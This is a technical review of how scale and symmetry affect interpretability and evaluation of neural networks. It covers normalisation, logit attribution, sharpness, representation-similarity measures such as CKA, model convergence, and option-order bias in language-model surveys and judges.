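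## Does the size of an activation or a weight matter?

Many interpretability tools keep a vector's direction and discard its length. Whether this is safe depends on where the vector is in the model, since length has an effect at some points but not at others.

### Where length drops out

RMSNorm divides a vector x by the root mean square of its coordinates, rms(x). Multiplying x by a positive number c also multiplies rms(x) by c, so

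cx / rms(cx) = cx / (c·rms(x)) = x / rms(x).

Multiplying a vector by a positive c also leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged, because the mean and the standard deviation both grow by that factor. Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation isn't quite exact. A transformer normalises the last residual-stream vector before scoring the possible next tokens, so the length of that vector has almost no effect on the prediction.

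Halfway through the model, length does have an effect. Suppose the stream for one token is (3, 4) in one case and (30, 40) in another. Both vectors point 53 degrees from the first axis. The next block normalises its input, so it computes the same result in both cases, say (0, 5), and adds it to the stream. The first stream becomes (3, 9), at 72 degrees, and the second becomes (30, 45), at 56 degrees. The same addition turned the short vector by about 18 degrees and the long one by only about 3. The final normalisation preserves this difference in direction.

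The length of the residual stream matters only relative to the length of the vectors that later blocks add to it. If the token embeddings and every block's output were ten times as long, the prediction would stay the same.

### Is cosine similarity arbitrary?

The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (30, 40) is 1, the highest possible value, although the next block affects them very differently. Cosine similarity is therefore too invariant for some purposes. It can also change when the model's function doesn't.

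Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied this in simple recommender systems. These systems learn a vector for each user and each item, and use the dot product of the two to predict how much the user will like the item. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The user's scores for the films are 3 and 1, and the films' cosine similarity is 0. If we multiply every film's first coordinate by 3 and divide every user's by 3, the scores stay the same, but the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.8. If we instead divide the films' first coordinates by 3 and multiply the users' by 3, the cosine similarity is −0.8.

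Whether training fixes the scaling of each coordinate depends on how it penalizes large numbers. Steck and colleagues prove that a penalty on the product of the two tables of vectors leaves the scaling free. In an extreme case, one permitted scaling makes every item similar only to itself. Separate penalties on the two tables determine the cosines uniquely, but nobody knows whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, even moderate rescalings greatly changed which items appeared to belong together.

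Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but blames the training objective. If every vector must have length 1, rescaling one coordinate would break that constraint, so the ambiguity disappears. This defence covers only models trained with an objective suited to such vectors. Dividing vectors by their length after ordinary training wouldn't help, because cosine similarity already divides by length.

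Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks. The residual stream has some protection, because RMSNorm allows only rotations and a common change of scale, neither of which affects a cosine. LayerNorm also ignores any constant added to all the coordinates, so researchers should subtract each vector's mean before comparing angles. Even then, a few outlier coordinates can dominate the cosine. Attention heads have less protection. In GPT-2, one could triple a coordinate of every key and divide the same coordinate of every query by 3, which would change the cosines between keys but not the model's predictions.

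### Does length carry information in a language model?

Guda (LessWrong, 2026) reports that residual-stream vectors in the models tested lie in a "remarkably thin shell", meaning that their lengths vary very little, so they differ mostly in direction. *Latent Undertow* (2026) simulated typing errors in an experiment on 100 prompts by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. This turned the activation at the affected token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the layer, but hardly changed its length.

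Probes also get little information from an activation's length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) used four sets of concepts to compare probes on full activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on lengths alone. Probes on full and rescaled activations were about equally accurate, while probes on lengths alone stayed close to chance.

But a probe's accuracy can't show how the model's output responds when an activation's length changes. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) tested this in Pythia-410M, a small language model. To compare length and direction fairly, the researchers changed one or the other and moved the activation the same distance either way. For example, a vector of length 20 moves a distance of 5 if it is rescaled to 15 or 25, or if it is rotated about 14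 degrees in a random direction. They did this to every token at eight middle layers, then measured the model's loss on ordinary text and how often it preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs".

| Distance moved | Rise in loss, length changed | Rise in loss, angle changed | Grammar accuracy, length changed | Grammar accuracy, angle changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
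| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

The unaltered model had a loss of 4.11 and a grammar accuracy of 89.5%. Changes of angle raised the loss more than changes of length did, by a factor of 43 when the distance was only 1, but changes of length reduced grammar accuracy more. Probe results would not have led us to expect this effect on grammar, since Vardhan and Teja could predict a word's part of speech with 81.6% accuracy from direction alone and only 29.7% from length alone, where chance was 16.7%.

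They suggest that length encodes how deeply a word is nested in the grammatical structure of its sentence. The evidence is thin, because the correlation between length and depth was 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in length. Length could also matter without encoding anything, because lengthening some vectors and shortening others changes how far later blocks can turn each one, as in the example with (3, 4) and (30, 40).

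Two changes that move an activation the same distance also aren't necessarily equally unusual. If activation lengths naturally vary little, a 25% change puts the length well outside its normal range. A rotation of 14 degrees moves the activation about as far, but it is much smaller than the rotation caused by a typo. However, a typo turns the activation in a direction that may have occurred in training, and a random rotation probably doesn't.

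The results also depend on the model. Changes of angle raised the loss far more than changes of length in a larger Pythia model and in OPT-1.3B. But in TinyLlama, small changes of length did about five times as much damage as changes of angle. Guda cites the Pythia result in support of studying direction but doesn't mention the TinyLlama result. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the reversal comes from RMSNorm, which TinyLlama shares with the Llama models. But LayerNorm and RMSNorm both ignore overall length, and TinyLlama was the only model in the study with RMSNorm, so the cause could easily be something else.

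### Dividing up a prediction

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component of a transformer contributed to a token's logit, its score before the softmax. The final residual-stream vector is the sum of the vectors that the components add to the stream, so the method divides each of these by the scale of the whole sum and takes its dot product with the token's output vector. These dot products add up exactly to the logit, apart from constant terms.

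This only works because every part is divided by the same frozen scale. Removing a component would change that scale. As a simplified example, suppose the final normalisation divides the stream by its length, and a token's logit is 10 times the first coordinate of the result. If the stream is (16, 12), its length is 20 and the logit is 8. One attention head wrote (7, 0) and another wrote (0, 12), so their attributions are 3.5 and 0.

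Removing the first head leaves (9, 12), which has length 15 and gives a logit of 6, so the logit falls by 2 rather than 3.5. Removing the second head leaves (16, 0) and gives a logit of 10, so this head was lowering the logit by 2 despite its attribution of 0. Attribution correctly describes what each head wrote, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing that head.

Researchers call it self-repair when removing a component does less damage than its attribution suggests. It is tempting to look for a backup component that takes over. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write that they first assumed models were doing this intentionally, but then found that normalisation was responsible for some of it. If S and S′ are the scales before and after the removal, then

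change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·(change in attribution).

For the first head above, this is (1/3)·8 − (4/3)·3.5 = −2. Shortening the stream amplifies everything that remains, including whatever else supports the correct token. Components often write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the stream. Rushing and Nanda studied a late head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Replacing its output with its output on unrelated text lowered the scale on 91% of those tokens, and replacing it with zeros lowered the scale on all of them.

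The clearest case was a head in the last layer of the same model, where no other head or neuron could respond to the removal. Setting its output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively. Across many layers and models, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough figure because the effect varied greatly between tokens and they had to cap extreme values. Other self-repair came from neurons that had been partly cancelling a head's contribution and cancelled less once the head was removed.

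They recommend either freezing the normalisation scale during the experiment or not using zeros as the replacement. They also think the search for circuits is fairly safe, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate seldom changes which ones count as important.

### What happens without normalisation

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between a head's direct logit attribution and the effect of removing that head's output from the final stream. In GPT-2 Small, the average difference was 49% of the average size of the effect. They then removed the source of this difference in four GPT-2 models by replacing division by each vector's own standard deviation with division by a fixed average. They changed one normalisation layer at a time and trained the model briefly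 after each change.

Without normalisation, loss on text similar to the training data was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than in the best version with normalisation. The attribution error fell to zero because every step between the final residual stream and the logits was now linear. The error was 58% in a control model that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation.

The altered models also show what normalisation did in the originals. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward layer, which write large vectors that affect all the logits about equally. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. But a large vector increases the normalisation scale, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less certain, much as the second head in the example lowered the logit. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of each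 of the three strongest confidence neurons with its average, the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium rose. The loss of the version without normalisation, which was also overconfident, didn't change. Judging these neurons only by their direct attributions could easily lead someone to conclude that they do almost nothing.

In the GPT-2 Medium models with normalisation, the first token's vector grew from about 500 to 3,600 in length, nearly ten times the length of other tokens' vectors, so not every vector in a language model lies in a thin shell. Without normalisation, its length stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% with normalisation to 45% without it, so the vector's unusual length explains little of why heads attend to the first token.

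Removing normalisation did not make attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, more accurate on 480 prompts like the sentences about Mary and John. Researchers had suspected that normalisation caused errors because lengthening or shortening a vector doesn't change its normalised value, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Other nonlinear steps in the transformer probably cause most of the error.

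The altered models are useful for exact attributions, but they are not perfect substitutes for the originals. The largest performed about as well as the original GPT-2 XL on most of a broader collection of text. However, it was extremely overconfident about a few unusual sequences, which raised its average loss to 130, compared with 2.4 for the original.

### Rescaling the weights

Weights can also change size without affecting the output. The earlier example rescaled one ReLU unit by 10, but any α > 0 works, and for a whole layer at once. A network with one hidden ReLU layer and weights θ₁ and θ₂ satisfies

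(θ₂/α)·ReLU(αθ₁x) = θ₂·ReLU(θ₁x).

In a deeper ReLU network without bias terms, we can multiply each layer's weights by its own positive constant without changing the output, as long as the product of the constants is 1. This rescales the hidden activations, which changes some similarity scores between networks.

The symmetry complicated a popular explanation of why neural networks work well on new data. Training searches for weights that minimise the loss. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they don't. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed that flat minima generalise better.

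Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that rescaling the weights can make the same function look flat or sharp. In a two-layer network with one weight per layer, trained on one example to map an input of 1 to an output of 1, the loss for positive weights is (θ₁θ₂ − 1)². The loss is zero at (1, 1) and at (0.1, 10), which give the same function. Adding 0.1 to θ₁ raises the loss to 0.01 from (1, 1) and to 1 from (0.1, 10). The largest curvature at a minimum is 2(θ₁² + θ₂²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (0.1, 10), and rescaling can make it as large as we like.

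Dinh and colleagues prove that if a minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has nonzero curvature, it has equally good copies that are arbitrarily sharp. If the weights are normalised before use, multiplying them by 10 leaves the output unchanged and divides the curvature by 100, so one can make the minimum as flat or as sharp as one likes. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays low, but that volume is infinite for every minimum.

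Training doesn't normally produce weights as lopsided as (0.1, 10), so sharpness could still be useful for comparing ordinary trained networks. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments had found flatter minima in networks that generalised well. But they argue that flatness can't fully explain generalisation if sharpness depends on which weights are used to represent the same function.

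### Correcting sharpness for scale

Adaptive sharpness addresses this by making the allowed change to each weight proportional to that weight's size. In the example, raising θ₁ by 10% increases the loss to 0.01 at both (1, 1) and (0.1, 10). *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) confirms that the 2017 criticism doesn't apply to this measure, then tests whether the measure predicts performance on new data, mainly in transformers.

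Removing the dependence on scale fixed the definition of sharpness but didn't make it a good predictor of test error. Among 56 image models with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, adaptive sharpness had either almost no correlation with test error or a negative one, meaning that sharper models did better. Across the experiments, it was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure that doesn't change when whole layers are rescaled, and notes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they track generalisation.

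da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that adaptive sharpness fails in transformers because it corrects for too few symmetries. Any invertible matrix applied to the query weights can cancel against its inverse applied to the key weights, but adaptive sharpness allows only for changes of scale, not for changes that mix coordinates. Their alternative, geodesic sharpness, treats all equivalent settings of the attention weights as a single point and measures distances between these points. They had to approximate the distances for transformers.

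They tested two versions using a rank correlation, which is 1 if sharper models always have a larger gap between training and test performance, and −1 if they always have a smaller one. For the simple networks, they used the test loss as the gap.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simple networks, artificial data | −0.68 | −0.83, −0.86 |
| 72 image transformers | −0.41 | −0.71, −0.70 |
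| 35 BERT models judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.06 | 0.28, 0.38 |

Correcting for more symmetries strengthened the correlation in every case, and revealed one in BERT that adaptive sharpness had not shown. But the sign still varied, so the flattest models tended to have a small gap between training and test performance in BERT and a large one in the image transformers. Da Silva and colleagues don't know why, and say that this limits the measure's use for prediction. They suspect that the cause involves symmetries in the data, which none of these measures takes into account.

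## When do two models represent things in the same way?

Rescaling can change a network's activations without changing what it computes. Comparing two separately trained networks is even harder, because neuron 12 in one has no particular counterpart in the other, and the networks may have different numbers of neurons. A similarity score therefore has to ignore some differences, and the ones it ignores determine its symmetries.

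### What each score ignores

To compare two layers, researchers run the same n inputs through both networks. They record the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's average. The main measures, starting with the one that ignores least, are:

- **Soft matching** pairs neurons that respond alike, so it ignores the order of the neurons. If one network is wider, a neuron can be shared between several partners.
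- **Procrustes distance** also ignores rotations and reflections. It is the smallest value of ‖Y − XR‖ over all rotations and reflections R, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- **Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)** ignores rotations and overall scale. Its formula is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖).
- **Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** ignores every invertible linear map, including stretches and shears. It looks for weighted sums of the neurons in X that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the neurons in Y, then averages the correlations.

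CKA is the cosine between two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each table contains the inner products between every pair of inputs. CKA equals 1 when the tables are proportional.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four inputs give the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Swapping the neurons changes none of the scores. If the activations are rotated by 45 degrees, each new neuron has a correlation of only 0.71 with the original neuron it best matches, so the soft matching score changes but the other three don't. Tripling the first neuron's activations lowers CKA from 1 to 160/(5.66 × 36.2) = 0.78 and raises the Procrustes distance from 0 to 4, but CCA stays at 1. Doubling both neurons' activations changes the Procrustes distance but not CKA or CCA. Some versions of Procrustes first scale both tables to the same size, so doubling doesn't affect them.

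Linear regression, another common choice, measures how well one network's activations predict the other's. It can undo any invertible linear map applied to the predicting network's activations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that a CKA close to 1 guarantees good linear prediction. The converse is false, as the tripled neuron shows.

### When a score ignores too much

The next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map, which is a good reason to ignore such maps when comparing representations. But *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) proves that a measure that ignores them all becomes useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

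Take three inputs and three neurons, and suppose that no row of X is a weighted sum of the others, so X has an inverse. For any other table Y of this kind,

Y = X(X⁻¹Y),

and X⁻¹Y is an invertible matrix. Y is therefore just X after a linear map that the measure ignores, so the two tables must get the same score whatever they contain. Using more inputs avoids this, but some convolutional networks have more neurons in a layer than there are images in their training set.

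Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, each trained from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, the most similar layer of another copy should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and five versions of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. But on transformers, every measure passed the test, and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

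"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" argues that the relative size of different directions carries information. Networks trained from different starting weights tend to share the directions in which their activations vary most, but canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives these directions no more weight than directions with almost no variance. Training tends to produce these shared directions, much as it tends to favour some coordinate axes. This doesn't show that two networks with differently stretched activations compute different functions.

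CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, so it can also miss important changes in low-variance directions. If two uncorrelated neurons have variances of 100 and 1, deleting the second leaves a CKA of 0.99995 with the original, even if the next layer depends on that neuron. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments on trained networks in which removing low-variance directions made probes much less accurate but hardly affected CKA.

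### The same function with a different score

CKA can also fall when a network's function stays exactly the same. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) tested this on three image classifiers by multiplying each neuron's activation by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate. Armenta did this 50 times per network and compared the last hidden layer before and after each rescaling on 25,000 images.

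| Measure | Score for identical activations | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, corrected for chance similarity | 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 1 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes distance, as a share of its maximum | 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Difference between the outputs | 0 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Although the two networks compute the same function, none of the activation measures that Armenta tested gave them the score that identical activations would get. A researcher who saw a CKA of 0.90 could easily conclude that one network had learned something slightly different.

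A range of 0 to 2 is wide, since a factor near zero almost silences a neuron, and factors closer to 1 would change the scores less. Matching pairs also had far higher CKA scores than other pairs, which scored between 0.36 and 0.54 for two different architectures and at most 0.06 for a trained network and an untrained one. CKA is therefore still useful for coarse comparisons, but a difference of a few hundredths may have nothing to do with function.

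This rescaling doesn't affect ordinary CCA, but CCA has the problem that Kornblith and colleagues identified. Armenta proposes comparing networks by their "knowledge matrix" instead. Near almost any input x, a ReLU network computes Jx + c, where J is a matrix and c is a vector. The knowledge matrix lists how much each pixel value contributes to each class score, with c in a separate column. Rescaling neurons doesn't change this matrix, because it depends only on the function the network computes near x. For the same reason, the matrix doesn't show how the hidden layers are organised. When Armenta used it to detect images altered to fool a small classifier, ordinary activations worked better with five of six detectors.

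### Making CKA say almost anything

Rescaling every neuron lowered CKA only moderately, but moving a single input's activation can bring it almost to zero. Davari and colleagues worked out what happens to the CKA between a set of activations and a copy in which one point has moved very far away. It approaches

(1/(n − 1)) · (‖x‖² / average ‖xᵢ‖²) · √D,

where x is the original position of the moved point and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. With 10,000 inputs, 25 effective dimensions and a point of typical length, the limit is 5/9,999, or about 0.0005. The other 9,999 points haven't moved at all.

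The change does not affect the network if the point moves at right angles to all the weights of the next layer, because that layer then receives the same input as before. Davari and colleagues also prove that moving a whole class of inputs can lower CKA without changing the boundary that separates the class from the others or the width of the gap between them. They developed an optimisation procedure that raises or lowers CKA while keeping a network's behaviour nearly the same. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they could alter several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance.

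Something similar happens in ordinary networks, where nobody has deliberately moved the activations. Researchers had noticed that many later layers of very large image networks had high CKA with one another, which suggested that these layers were doing much the same thing. Later work, which Davari and colleagues cite, traced the high CKA to a few inputs with dominant activations.

Noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers a representation with k dimensions and a copy of it with a lot of noise added in other directions. Over P data points, the CKA between them is at most on the order of √(k/P), which is 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 points. A later layer could still recover the original from the copy.

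*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an attempt to train language models with different internal features by penalising high CKA between them. CKA fell, but the models' predictions hardly changed. The gradients of the prediction loss also remained similar, which suggested that the models had lowered CKA without learning different features. In image classifiers, the same penalty made the gradients less similar.

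### Is there a best measure?

There is no general ground truth for how similar two representations are, so *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) evaluates similarity measures with six tests, each with its own standard. In two tests, a measure should give lower similarity to models whose predictions differ more. In the other four, it should detect a difference that the researchers created, for example by training some models on random labels or giving them a shortcut to the right answer. None of the 24 measures tested was consistently the best.

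Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models trained on the same images, using a test that favors strict measures of similarity. They checked whether each measure rated models with the same type of architecture and training as more alike than models of different types. Their score was the difference between the two average similarities, divided by the typical spread of the similarities. It was 3.95 for representational similarity analysis, 3.91 for CKA and 3.59 for soft matching, and lower for linear prediction.

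The result supports using a strict measure to learn how a model was built or trained, but not to learn whether two models contain the same information. Two architectures could well store the same information in differently stretched coordinates, and a measure that separates them would then be responding to the difference in coordinates.

### Choosing what to compare

All these measures start from a table of activations. Researchers must first choose which inputs to include and whether to average some of them together. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) argue in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that these choices can matter more than the measure. No symmetry of the measure can correct for them, because researchers make these choices before applying the measure.

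They tested this on vowels, because the right arrangement of vowels is known independently of any model. Vowels differ mainly in two resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, which standard software can measure from a recording. For 15 languages and 27 representations of speech, they averaged the activations for each vowel and compared the distances between these averages with the acoustic distances between the vowels. A perfect match scores 1. The median score was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for simple features calculated from the sound spectrum, and 0.50 for untrained networks.

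The claim was that trained models capture vowels better than the simple features do. Khaous and Wisniewski drew many random sets of five vowels from the 28 vowel categories in their English data. The trained models' advantage was only 0.0545, but it differed by 0.146 on average between two such sets. When they allowed only sets whose vowels were about as spread out as those of real languages, the difference was still about twice the advantage. Increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 changed the advantage by only 0.005.

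Other routine decisions also favoured some systems over others:

- Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by 0.03. This made weak models look closer to strong ones.
- In Polish, the simple features were ahead by 0.047. Changing the minimum length for a vowel recording reduced their lead to 0.002.
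- Reporting each model at its best layer gave deep models more chances at a high score than the simple features, which have only one layer. This accounted for 46% of the trained models' reported margin.

By comparison, the choice of measure made little difference to the results. Representational similarity analysis, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and all three ranked the trained models above the simple features. But much of this agreement came from the easy distinction between trained and untrained networks. Among the 16 trained models and simple features, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

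The paper's title is too strong if the aim is to rank models. In English, the rankings of these 16 models by representational similarity analysis and by Procrustes had a correlation of 0.64. Rankings by a single measure on two random sets of 14 vowels had a correlation of 0.84, but this fell to 0.31 with sets of only five vowels. So the choice of measure affected the ranking more than the choice of vowels did, unless there were very few vowels, but the choice of vowels had more effect on the size of the advantage. Khaous and Wisniewski draw the same distinction in their results.

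How far this extends beyond speech is uncertain. The result about which vowels to include comes from English alone. Many comparisons of neural networks use one row per input, so they have no categories to merge, but someone still has to choose the inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing every category in a comparison, because no summary statistic they tried predicted which sets of categories would distort the result.

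### Are models converging?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality. As part of their evidence, they gave pictures to vision models, which had learned from images, and the matching captions to language models, which had learned from text. Better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

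Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of this trend comes from the size of the models. Better models tend to be wider, and CKA rises with width even if two representations are unrelated. For two tables of independent Gaussian noise with n inputs and d neurons each, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.2 for 250 neurons and 0.8 for 4,000. Better models also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest similarity between any two layers. Comparing more pairs of layers raises the highest score expected by chance.

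Their correction randomly reassigns the captions to the pictures, which removes any real relation, and repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many repetitions, they take the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a narrow pair of models with s = 0.36 and τ = 0.2 gets a calibrated score of 0.2. So does a wide pair with s = 0.84 and τ = 0.8, although its raw score is more than twice as high.

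Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours, a measure that finds the ten nearest neighbours of each input in each model and counts how many the two models share. Two unrelated models would share only about 1% of them by chance, regardless of width.

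They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall geometry, and say this "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis. The remaining correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are weaker evidence of a trend but don't rule one out.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours looks at small neighbourhoods and ignores exact distances, while CKA looks at all the inputs together and depends on numerical similarities. The results might therefore differ because CKA uses exact numbers, not because it works at a larger scale.

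To separate the two, they used a measure that covers all the inputs but does not depend on exact distances. They built each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects every input, and counted the links that each pair of models shared. After the same calibration, all 204 pairs agreed more than expected by chance, and agreement generally rose with model size. The tree scores and the nearest-neighbour scores had a rank correlation of 0.97.

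They then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two models. A link that is 10% longer in one model gets 39% of full credit under a moderate version of this rule and almost none under a strict version. The average score fell to 35–39% of its original value under the moderate rule and to about 6% under the strict one, with little difference between neighbourhoods and trees. A stricter rule is bound to lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, the advantage of larger models also shrank. They argue that models converge on which inputs are related, near or far, but much less on the distances between them.

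The tree depends more on neighbourhoods than this suggests. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join an input to its nearest neighbour. Two models that agree only about close neighbours would still share many links. You et al. accept that the tree captures just one form of global structure, and that others may converge differently.

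The distances in two models can match only weakly even if the models compute the same function, because rescaling neurons changes distances without changing the function. Rescaling can also change which inputs are nearest neighbours, as it did in the *Gauge Freedom* experiments. Both studies of convergence used the same 1,024 pictures and captions for their main results, so those results can't show how much the trend depends on the choice of inputs. However, both studies found similar patterns when they compared video models with language models.

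## Do models give the same answer to an equivalent question?

Claims about what a model believes, prefers or can do often rest on behavioural tests, which use only the model's answers. These tests assume symmetries too. If a model picks "yes" from a list, the researcher assumes that it would still pick "yes" if the list were reversed or the question reworded. If it accepts a statement, the researcher assumes that it would reject the negation. The first assumption is invariance, since the answer should stay the same, and the second is equivariance, since the answer should flip when the statement is negated.

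### The model that always picks A

Suppose a survey question is whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, with "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. A model that always picks A appears to support the charge, but appears to oppose it if "no" comes first. Averaging over both orders gives 50% support, which is easy to mistake for a balanced view.

| Model | Support, "yes" first | Support, "yes" second | Average |
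|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Undecided in either order | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans towards "yes", but more strongly towards A | 98% | 12% | 55% |

Averaging the third model's probabilities over the two option orders almost hides its preference for "yes". Its log-odds of choosing "yes" are 1 from the content, plus 3 if "yes" is option A or minus 3 if it is option B, which gives 4 or −2. Without the position effect, it would choose "yes" 73% of the time. Averaging the log-odds recovers the 1, but averaging the probabilities gives about 55%.

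*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports how Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered a multiple-choice question about which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. The model answered A in all four orders tested, so it was right only when heat was option A. In the other three orders, heat received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the wrong option at A received the rest. Counting the answers produces a four-way tie, but averaging the probabilities puts heat first, because each wrong option received a high probability only at A.

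### Whose opinions does a model represent?

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models. They repeated each question with the options in different orders, using every possible order where that was practical. They defined a model's A-bias on a question with k options as

P(model picks A, over random orders) − 1/k.

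A-bias is 0.5 for a model that always picks A and zero for an undecided one, so it distinguishes the two even though their averages are the same. All 43 models had substantial A-bias, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer.

When averaged over orders, the answers of the base models (those without training to follow instructions) were almost uniform for every question. Position bias can cause this, as in the table, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because the larger base models had less position bias and were just as close to uniform. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions. Even so, GPT-4, the model most similar to the US population, was closer to the census than to a uniform answer on only six of the 25 questions.

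These results undermine the popular method of comparing a model's answers with those of different social groups to find out whose opinions it represents. Suppose a model splits 50–50 on every question, while one group splits 55–45 and another 95–5. The model will seem to represent the first group, whatever the questions are about. Earlier work had found that base models were most aligned with lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Roman Catholic groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that, in the surveys used, these groups' responses were the most evenly spread across the answer options.

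### Does option order still matter?

Option order now has almost no effect on the best models when they can answer the question. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reshuffled the options in 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7%, and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 98.0%. Frontier models changed their answers on 0.5 to 6.2% of questions. Small models changed theirs on 25 to 30%, but gained about as many correct answers as they lost, which suggests randomness more than a preference for a position.

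These questions are a weak test of what a model does when it has no clear answer, because a model that is right 99% of the time is rarely uncertain. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) contains questions of judgement, with the options in random order. On arms control questions with two options, a GPT model chose the second position in 61.8% of 6,704 answers, and a Claude model chose it in 54.7%. On questions about nuclear proliferation, both models were within 0.3 percentage points of an even split. The effect of position has therefore persisted on some topics and disappeared on others, even within one model.

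Answers on opinion scales can also be stable. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing a scale that ran from strong agreement to strong disagreement changed the overall result only from 0.570 to 0.584.

### Models as judges

Developers often show a model two answers and ask which is better. If they swap the order, the model should still prefer the same answer, which is now in the other position.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures a judge's position bias by how far its share of verdicts for the first position is from 50%. The bias was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning models generally had less bias than small, cheap ones. But opposite errors cancel in this measure, so a judge that favours the first position on half of its doubtful pairs and the second on the other half scores zero.

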